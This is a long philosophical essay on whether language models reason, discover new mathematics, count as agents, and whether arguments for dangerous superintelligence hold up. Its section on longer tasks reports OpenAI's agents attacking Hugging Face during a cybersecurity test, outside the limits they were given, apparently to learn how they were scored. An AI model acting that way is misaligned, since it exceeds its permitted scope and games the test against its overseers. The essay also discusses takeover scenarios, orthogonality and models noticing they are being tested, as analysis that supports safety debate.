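
### Three kinds of creativity

Whether a discovery counts against a critic depends on what kind of discovery it is. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity:

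- **Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new within a way of thinking whose rules stay the same, such as a new chess opening.
- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. In the 19th century, for example, geometers gave up Euclid's assumption that only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line.

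Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out for herself that there is no largest prime number has been creative, although Euclid proved it long ago.

If models only retrieve text, they can't do any of this, except perhaps produce a new combination by chance. Chollet's description of models as interpolating between known cases allows for combination and a little exploration. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote in March 2025 that AI was only filling in the blanks between existing facts, which he called "manifold filling". As Slashdot summarises his argument, a real breakthrough requires a system to question its own training data and ask questions that nobody expected. His view allows for much more than the other two, because models could solve any number of problems that people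 set them and still fall short of his standard, which most working scientists also rarely meet.

### Open problems in mathematics

The first well-known claim that a language model had solved open problems turned out to be a mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. People at OpenAI had mistaken finding existing solutions for discovering new ones, which is the confusion that critics such as LeCun warn about.

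Bloom later helped the research organisation Epoch AI design a test that rules this out. He chose 68 Erdős problems that he considered difficult and important, all unsolved in August 2026. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They had no internet access, only an offline collection of older papers, and they got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

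When Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, it solved three more. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections of members add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős thought there was a limit to such savings. He conjectured that for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, the largest member of any such set with *n* members is at least

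*c* × 2^*n*.

Astra disproved this conjecture, so for every *c*, some set does better. No one had known whether the conjecture was true, so the model could not have gotten the answer from any text.

But Astra was unreliable. It solved two of the five problems every time it tried, but needed several attempts at the other three, and all 172 attempts at other problems failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Writing proofs in Lean made the test harder, because a short argument can rely on a known theorem that nobody has yet translated into Lean. In one earlier case, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and machines had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many in a single release by OpenAI.

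An AI proof from earlier in 2026 is closer to what Patel asked for. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and that within days related techniques had solved other important problems. In Boden's terms this is at least combinational creativity, and other mathematicians could use the result.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results by Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, while staff helped to prepare the papers and write the Lean versions. One result answered whether every group, a structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry, is sofic, meaning roughly that rearrangements of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote a 2019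 paper on the subject, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". But as Scientific American points out, OpenAI didn't mention in its press release that the solution built on two recent papers by people. The omission makes the announcement misleading, though human mathematicians also normally build on other people's papers.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that the main obstacle is often asking a model the right question. He quotes a claim that two models already on the market have since proved, in ordinary chat sessions, that some groups are not sofic. If that claim is true, Cowen's joke was partly right about the models of 2026. But someone who chooses that problem after the announcement already knows that a model can solve it, which is a valuable hint.

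### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presents 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, produced by another model that the company had not made public. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. An average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The French mathematician and Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that 16 of the solved problems were ones he had worked on for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

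OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. One paper's argument depended on the error, and the other two used the same construction. OpenAI revised 14 more, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected others to find further errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

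Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Human checking also mattered for OpenAI's best-known claim, a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI published the solution in September with a Lean proof, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

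It is also uncertain how much of the Navier–Stokes solution was new. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof can't settle the dispute because it shows only that an argument is valid, not where the ideas came from.

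Outsiders also can't tell how much help the model had with the other results. OpenAI said nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but it has not published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat the claim as unverified until others can repeat the results with the same model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. A list of successes shows that a system can make discoveries but gives a poor idea of how often it does, which is why the small test by Epoch AI is useful.

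The release also bears on Wolf's complaint that AI doesn't ask new questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this, Infobae reports, so it remains a guess. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Wolf said was missing. To meet his standard fully, it would also need to pick questions that turn out to matter.

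On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed claim about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Overturning such a belief is impressive, but it isn't transformational in Boden's sense, because the rules for what counts as an algorithm or a proof stay the same. In one respect this is true of every theorem. A critic who demands a transformation should therefore say what would count as one in mathematics, or no result could meet the demand.

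Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. Patel's own example was a medical cure, which doctors have to test on patients to find out whether it works. If deciding what is worth showing, and what evidence would show it, takes more than knowledge and technical skill, a critic could reasonably expect models to do worse in fields like medicine. We can't judge from their success at proving theorems whether that expectation is right.

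### Discovery and understanding

These results count most heavily against the claim that language models only store and retrieve, because no text contained the answer to Erdős's first problem. A critic can reply that the model retrieved known methods and recombined them. This may be true, but using what one already knows to reach a new conclusion is thinking, unless thinking must be conscious. The proofs also count against the view that models can only pass on what people already know.

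A model that solves a hard problem may still have needed a lot of training to do it, so such results don't answer the complaint that models learn inefficiently. Wolf's complaint is weaker than it was, but nobody has shown that a model has changed how scientists think about their field.

It is harder to say whether the models understand what they discover. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. Its author, William McCune, gave it a few equations, and it derived new ones for about eight days until it reached a proof. It had no library of facts, and hardly anyone thinks it understood algebra. If reaching a new conclusion is enough to count as thinking, EQP was thinking a little. People can also discover things they don't understand. In 1949 the psychiatrist John Cade found that lithium calms mania, and researchers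 still disagree about how it works.

Unlike EQP, a language model can choose among methods from all over mathematics, and blind search would almost never reach proofs as long as some of these. This makes it more plausible that the model grasps how the ideas fit together. However, experts find some of the manuscripts unintelligible, and e15 reports that AI proofs often establish that a theorem is true without making clear why. Bad writing is weak evidence of poor understanding, because a mathematician can understand a proof and explain it terribly. The mismatch Hansen found is more troubling, because if the two versions were meant to be the same proof, the written argument is an unreliable guide to how the system solved the problem, like Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

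Mathematicians can test whether a student understands a proof by removing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking which step fails, or by asking the student to adapt the idea to a neighbouring problem. They could test a model the same way on a theorem it has proved. Because the theorem is new, the model could not have learned the answers from a textbook.

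## Does having knowledge and skill make a system an agent?

Neither knowledge nor skill is enough to make a system an agent. An encyclopaedia contains a vast number of facts but doesn't try to achieve anything. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than we are, but if one of its keys sticks, it won't look for another way to get the sum right. An agent may also need very little knowledge. A chess engine has the rules, a way of scoring positions and a method for searching through moves, but almost no other facts, and no information about who plays chess or why. Yet if its opponent blocks an attack on the king, it finds another.

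Critics who say that language models have information but no goals compare them to an encyclopaedia. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what an agent is and on what software surrounds the model.

### Running a model in a loop

Suppose someone wants the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin that arrives before noon on Friday, and wants the details saved in a file. Software can use a language model to do this as follows:

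1. The software writes a prompt containing the task, a list of available tools (such as a timetable search and a command for saving files) and any notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model continues the prompt, one token at a time, and produces a command to search the timetable.
3. The software recognises the command, runs the search and gets a list of trains.
4. It adds the command and the list to the prompt and calls the model again. If the cheapest train is sold out, the model may now produce a command to check the next one.
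5. The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished, or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.
6. If the prompt gets too long, the software has the model summarise it and keeps the summary as notes.

The weights stay the same throughout. The software supplies the memory and the ability to act, and it includes the task in the model's input at every step.

The best-known example in philosophy is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The Sorbonne Université lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a town of 25 characters, each run by such a loop. The software scored each memory's importance from 1 to 10 and used the scores to decide which memories to put in the next prompt. From time to time it also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day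 party. It invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event, although nobody had programmed those steps.

### Beliefs, desires and useful predictions

On the standard philosophical account, which Donald Davidson set out in 1963, people act intentionally when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause what they do. For example, a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes the café opposite is open. The desire and belief also have to cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not do it intentionally.

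A bare language model may represent desires without having any. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that predicting text involves inferring, at least approximately, what the writer is trying to communicate. A good continuation of a half-written letter from a tenant who wants to end a lease has to serve the tenant's aim, but the same model will serve the landlord's aim equally well if the prompt is the landlord's reply. Similarly, a novelist's idea of a murderer's motives affects what she writes, even though she doesn't share them.

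In the loop, the task stays the same while the information changes. Representations of the goal and the situation together cause commands that tend to achieve the goal, which looks much more like Davidson's pattern. The software carries out these commands, so the file really appears on the disk, even if the model is still only continuing a story about a helpful assistant.

Dennett's interpretationism requires only that attributing a goal to a system helps explain what it does. A player can sensibly predict that a strong chess engine will try to capture an undefended queen, but can't beat it by working through its code during a game. The train-finding loop has a goal by this standard too, since we can predict that it will look for another train if the cheapest is sold out. For a bare model, the most useful prediction is usually about the character whose words it is continuing.

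### Learning what works

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. In supervised learning, developers show a system inputs with the correct outputs and adjust it to match them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and developers reward the results. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only systems trained this way learn to exploit how their outputs affect what happens to them next.

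The quantity that reinforcement learning usually tries to increase shows why. It is the total reward over time,

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₖ is the reward *k* steps from now and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. A chess move that wins a pawn, worth 1, and leads to nothing else scores 1. A move that gives up a pawn but wins 10 three moves later scores

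−1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 6.29.

A system trained on this total can learn to make the sacrifice because of what it leads to. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model's guess doesn't affect what it sees next, because the next token always comes from the training text.

According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin later applied a similar test to language models. He considers a chatbot without further training a borderline case, because it may or may not learn systematically from its prompt. A chatbot trained on human feedback passes, though he notes that its training rewards single responses rather than whole conversations. The characters in Park's town pass because their memories and reflections help them learn which actions serve their goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones.

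Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions instead of relying on one test, so a system can be more of an agent in some respects and less in others. The table applies these dimensions to a bare model and to the train-finding loop.

| Dimension | Bare language model | Same model in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking some state despite disturbances | At most, accurate prediction of text | Tries another way when one fails |
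| Autonomy: acting without being set going, and learning | Does nothing until someone prompts it | Takes many steps after one request, and learns only through its notes |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without a human go-between | Produces text that a person may act on | Changes files and uses websites directly |
| Planning: choosing steps for the sake of later ones | Little opportunity in a single answer | Can write a plan, follow it and revise it |
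| Intentionality: acting for reasons it can reflect on | Doubtful | Can state and revise reasons, but these may not be what produced the action |

Dung treats goal-directedness as essential to agency, since a robot that moved at random could have large effects and still not be an agent. He thinks large language models have at least the minimal goal of predicting text accurately. This is hard to reconcile with his view that pocket calculators have no goals because they don't continuously seek or maintain any state. A bare model that gives one prediction and stops doesn't seem to do so either.

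Dung also distinguishes two ways of controlling behaviour. A system with goal-directed control works out the expected value of each action *a*,

EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *V*(*s*),

where *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the value of that outcome. A system with habitual control stores a value for the action itself. Imagine a rat that has learned that pressing a lever brings a food pellet 90% of the time. If a pellet is worth 10, pressing is worth 9. Now the rat eats some pellets elsewhere and falls ill, so their value drops to −10. A goal-directed rat recalculates, gets −9 and stops pressing. A habitual rat still has 9 stored for pressing, and continues until bad results wear the number down.

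In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this method to show that rats can be goal-directed. It would also work on the train-finding loop if the user cancelled the trip halfway through. If the loop still saved the timetable, it would be following a routine. If it stopped, its behaviour would depend on whether the result was still wanted. Stopping once would prove little, because the model's training text contains many stories in which people cancel trips. Researchers would need to try unusual ways of making a result worthless.

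### Must an agent be conscious or alive?

On other accounts, the loop would not be an agent however well it did on such tests. Searle denied that computers have any agency because he thought real desires require consciousness. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires always partly consist of representations that involve some pleasure or displeasure, which would mean that a system without feelings has no desires. Enactivists, who explain minds in terms of how living things maintain themselves, find the beginnings of agency in bacteria, which stay alive by moving away from harmful chemicals. According to AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism*, Dennett also came to require more, suggesting in 2017 that a genuine mind must consist of parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency.

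On these accounts, the answer is the same for the bare model and the loop, because a timetable search and a file of notes do not add feelings or a metabolism. Whether that answer is "no" depends on whether the model is already conscious. Geoffrey Hinton said in June 2026 that he believes current models are conscious (Big Technology, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). His evidence is that they sometimes ask whether someone is testing them, and researchers then describe them as "aware" of the test. Critics answer that a model can detect a test without experiencing anything. In *Don’t mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, Schneider sees no compelling evidence that chatbots are conscious and attributes their talk of inner lives to the human writing they learned from. She adds that a superintelligence might have no experiences.

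Hinton's argument is weak, since the ordinary word "aware" covers both noticing something and having an experience of it. But neither side has a test for consciousness that the other accepts. One practical reason to define agency without mentioning consciousness, as Dung does, is that otherwise nobody could tell which systems are agents until someone had worked out which are conscious. Another reason is that if only conscious or living things can be agents, a chess engine is no more an agent than an encyclopaedia, and we need a new word for what the engine does when it finds another way to attack.

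### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models are agents but have no intelligence, which reverses the usual objection that they have something like intelligence but aren't agents. He says they act successfully and learn to do better, but don't think, reason or understand. A sea wave also affects the world, but it can't learn to do so better. Floridi points out that people have always dealt with animal agents and believed in spiritual ones, such as gods and ghosts. He considers AI a new form of agency, in which success no longer requires understanding.

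Floridi's evidence that the models lack intelligence has become less convincing. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to answer "Laura". He admitted even then that such errors tend to disappear once people publish them. The later results on unfamiliar puzzles and open problems make it much harder to maintain that models never reason. Floridi could say that even those successes involve no understanding, but then he would be using "understanding" to mean something that no test of performance could detect.

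Floridi explains how machines can succeed without understanding. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), he wrote that people have "enveloped" the world in devices and data, making it suit machines. A dishwasher cleans plates well because someone built a box in which spraying hot water is enough. He concluded that being better at tasks is not the same as being better at thinking, and that apocalyptic visions of AI are "just silly". In his view, the danger is that people will misuse their technology.

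Agency without intelligence doesn't support this conclusion and, if anything, supports the opposite one. If machines can act effectively without understanding anything, their lack of understanding does not protect us from them. The point about envelopes is a better reason for calm, because a dishwasher can't work outside its box, but the box for software is very large. Banks, power companies and governments all run on computers that a program can reach, and people built these systems to respond to typed commands. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi has since argued that we should stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are, which is also a sensible question for someone worried about superintelligence.

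### Does it matter whether a machine wants anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They often write that AIs will "want" things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they mean an AI will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting when things change, not that it will have human feelings. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the example of a blender. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

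Another part of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, presents this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. A rock rolling downhill stops in the first hollow. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre got her to repeat this forty times. A wasp from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

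Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept producing more flexible animals because flexible behaviour overcomes more obstacles, and that training AI to succeed at hard tasks will likewise make it more flexible. They compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who knows the map and can plan a new route when a road is closed. This is close to the difference between recall and reasoning. Someone who believes today's models mostly recall therefore has some reason to think they are poor agents, but the world models LeCun wants to build would make AI systems better agents.

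Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, objects that this "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". It argues that a computer only follows instructions. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell from a program's code what its output will be like, and the post warns against treating our inability to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. It adds that goal-oriented behaviour is a property of an AI's training, not evidence of independent agency. The warning is sound, but explaining goals by training doesn't show that they are unreal. Evolution and upbringing explain why people want sugar and approval, but people still want them. One reader asked below the post why computation can't give rise to desires if brains also compute.

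In The Hinternet, the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu accuses AI's more fervent prophets of retreating. He says they used to predict that machines would develop malign intentions and now insist that it is irrelevant whether they do. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess engine Stockfish wants to win, they answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." Smith-Ruiu replies that it matters "predictively" whether an AI becomes conscious and whether it wants anything. He thinks much of their argument makes sense only if the machines become conscious.

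He treats consciousness and wanting together, but they matter differently for prediction. Two people who agree on how a program and its computer work should predict the same outputs, even if they disagree about whether the program is conscious. We know less about how animals work, so it helps to know that a dog is in pain, because pain usually goes with limping and whining. Finding out that a machine was conscious might similarly tell us something about how it works, but its makers can examine its workings directly, and what they find would be a better guide to its behavior.

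Smith-Ruiu has a stronger case about wanting. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't enjoy the sound or think it does any good, and the urge is unconnected to anything else he cares about. According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin uses this example to argue that having a goal is not the same as having a desire. A desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a person's desires fit together. People get bored with a hobby, give up one ambition because it conflicts with another, and sometimes disapprove of what they want. The characters in Park's town can't do any of this, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

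Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini disagree. They argue that such systems plausibly have desires according to almost every leading theory of the mind, and that Butlin's side has to justify any extra condition. They add one condition themselves to rule out puppets. A marionette has no desires because the puppeteer's beliefs about each movement explain that movement. The characters meet this condition because no designer had beliefs about their particular outputs.

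The dispute matters for prediction, as Smith-Ruiu says. A woman who wants to hear music will turn the radio off when her baby falls asleep, but Quinn's man won't. Someone who assumed that a machine's goals were like human desires could expect it to give up a harmful goal, and might be badly wrong. But this doesn't help Smith-Ruiu against Yudkowsky and Soares. They fear a powerful system that pursues something without the many other concerns that restrain most people, and such a system would be more like the man with the radios than like a person with desires.

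### Longer tasks, and an attack during a test

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks in loops with tools. From the results it estimates a curve of roughly the form

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time that the task takes a person and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The figure had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

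The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the model runs, and a model fails half of the tasks of that length. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR also regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

The rise in task length from minutes to hours is good evidence that models in loops have become much better at steering towards a result, at least in software. Someone who spends a day on a software problem normally meets unforeseen errors, and a model that finishes the same work usually has to deal with some of them. A bare model that gives one answer and stops would be of little use on such tasks. Length alone doesn't show that a system pursues a goal, since a clock can run for years without adapting to anything.

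In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which was not supposed to be part of the test. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

This was goal-directed behaviour by the standards of Dennett, Dung, or Yudkowsky and Soares, and it went outside the limits that OpenAI had set. It doesn't show whether the agents wanted anything in Butlin's sense, or how the goal led to the attack. The agents may have represented a good score as valuable and worked out that attacking would help them get one. Or training may have rewarded probing for the scoring method so often that they did it out of habit, like the rat that keeps pressing the lever. Researchers could try to find out by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the network and telling the agents that nobody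 will score them. The agents should stop if they were after the score and carry on if they were acting from habit.

Calling the programs agents also affects whom people blame. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people confer in social situations, not a property found inside a system. They warn that companies may have an incentive to describe their models as agentic, because it shifts blame from the company to the model. The warning is useful whether or not they are right about agency, because we can hold a company responsible for what an agent does, just as we hold a dog's owner responsible when the dog bites someone, even though the dog pursues its own goals.

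## Do arguments for superintelligence depend on confusing knowledge with thinking?

A chess engine pursues checkmate and harms nobody, so pursuing a goal is not enough to make a machine dangerous. The standard argument adds that a machine could eventually outperform people at almost everything, that people could not control it, and that its intelligence would not guarantee good goals. These claims require different things of the machine.

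| Claim | Stored knowledge | Problem-solving skill | Understanding | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine could outperform people at almost every intellectual task | A great deal, or a way of getting it | Yes | Enough to answer what-if questions | No, since it could wait to be asked |
| It could design better machines, which would design better ones | Of how to build AI | Yes, at least in AI research | Of how a design affects performance | Some, unless people run each round |
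| People could not control it | Of people and their systems | Yes, more than its opponents have | Of how people would respond | Yes |
| Any level of intelligence can go with any goal | None in particular | Yes, this is what "intelligence" means here | Any amount, as long as it leaves the goal alone | Yes, since the machine needs a goal |

All of these claims require more than a store of facts. Someone who argues that language models will soon be superintelligent because they already know more than any person confuses knowledge with thinking. But that is only one way to support the claim in the top row, and I. J. Good and Bostrom did not use it. The claim in the bottom row has a different problem. It is not obvious that a machine could understand everything else without reconsidering its goal.

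### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would be beyond our control, they imagine something with general intelligence, like a human mind but better, that could reflect on its goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to goals that are already fixed. If the word changes meaning partway through, the argument fails.

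In their view, using the same sense of "intelligence" throughout does not help. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. A machine that greatly exceeded human abilities should be able to do the same, so it would not keep just any goal.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Go programs already play better than any human and threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess machine that works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help it win. Müller and Cannon object that such a machine would have to widen its frame, the set of things it treats as relevant, beyond the chessboard. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways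 to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its frame as the general does, they see no reason why it would not also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon imagine an improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also suppose it could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

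Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether it would be better to spare people. But intelligence also keeps us from false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", sparing people may not be better, in which case the machine will not conclude that it is. If "better" means "causing less suffering", the machine can agree that sparing people is better and still not care.

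Reflection need not change this. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will therefore switch only if

E(paperclips | switch) > E(paperclips | don't switch),

where E is the number it expects. Normally, switching would mean far fewer paperclips. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips.

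The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not recognise that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that a machine which did so could not have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He admits that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. That assumption would be false if there were moral truths independent of anyone's goals, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if discovering them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each an even chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all three together a one in eight chance, which would lower the risk but not remove it. Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare us, since Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

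Müller and Cannon can point out that people reflect on their goals and change them. But people have many goals, and usually judge one by the others. A man may stop counting sand because he is lonely, but a machine whose only goal was to count sand would have no such reason to stop. Real AI systems, trained on human writing and feedback, may have many conflicting tendencies and so be more like the man. If so, Häggström's reasoning about a single fixed goal is a poor guide to what they would do, though their better tendencies would not necessarily prevail.

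The charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" therefore fails. "Skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments" fits both premises and includes the ability to widen the frame. OpenAI's agents went far outside the frame of their test when they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how they were being scored. This suggests that a system can widen its frame without questioning its aim, though it does not show that the agents were unable to question theirs. The charge still leaves a serious doubt about the orthogonality thesis, which depends on disputed views about morality and motivation. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage.

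### Three ways to outperform people

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to his book, summarises as follows:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that they can divide among themselves.
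- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, as humans can do things that other animals can't.

Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the others. He also thought machines had large physical advantages, with parts that run ten million times faster than neurons. A mind that thought ten million times faster than we do would do a year's thinking in about three seconds. Machines also have advantages in software, since people can copy and edit a program and some programs could share memories.

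Running a system faster, or running more copies of it, only multiplies what it can already do. If a system can recall facts but can't reason, speed and copying will produce more recall but no reasoning. Anyone who expects superintelligence by either route therefore has to show first that a machine can think about as well as a competent person, and its store of facts does not show this. Even then, adding minds may not help with every task. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that companies and governments, which are collective intelligences of a sort, often respond more slowly than the people in them.

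### Only better equipment?

Bernard Jennings argues that the word "superintelligence" rests on a category error. He says people point to faster hardware, more computing power and machines that improve themselves, and conclude that a new kind of mind is coming. Jennings thinks they are describing "super-equipped intelligence", which works in the same way as existing intelligence but with better resources. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the speed of a chip that machines will have thoughts beyond our comprehension. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and his speed superintelligence is human thinking done faster. Most of what Jennings calls super-equipped intelligence would therefore count as superintelligence, which leaves only Bostrom's quality superintelligence in dispute.

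Here Jennings relies on a theory that intelligence is the ability to resolve incoherence under constraint. According to the theory, three types of constraint and four ways of resolving them yield eight modes of thinking, and no others are possible, so a system that used all eight as well as possible would have reached a ceiling. But three types and four ways give twelve combinations, and excluding four requires a good reason. The number also depends on how broadly one defines each mode. If "reorganising" covers every change in how ideas fit together, the definition itself rules out any new mode.

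Even if the list were complete, we could not infer from it how high the ceiling on intelligence is. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A pocket calculator and a computer that proves new theorems could both consist entirely of NAND gates. Needing only one basic operation does not limit how good a computer's programs can be. The standard argument is about outcomes, and Jennings concedes that more computing power "changes which outcomes can be reached".

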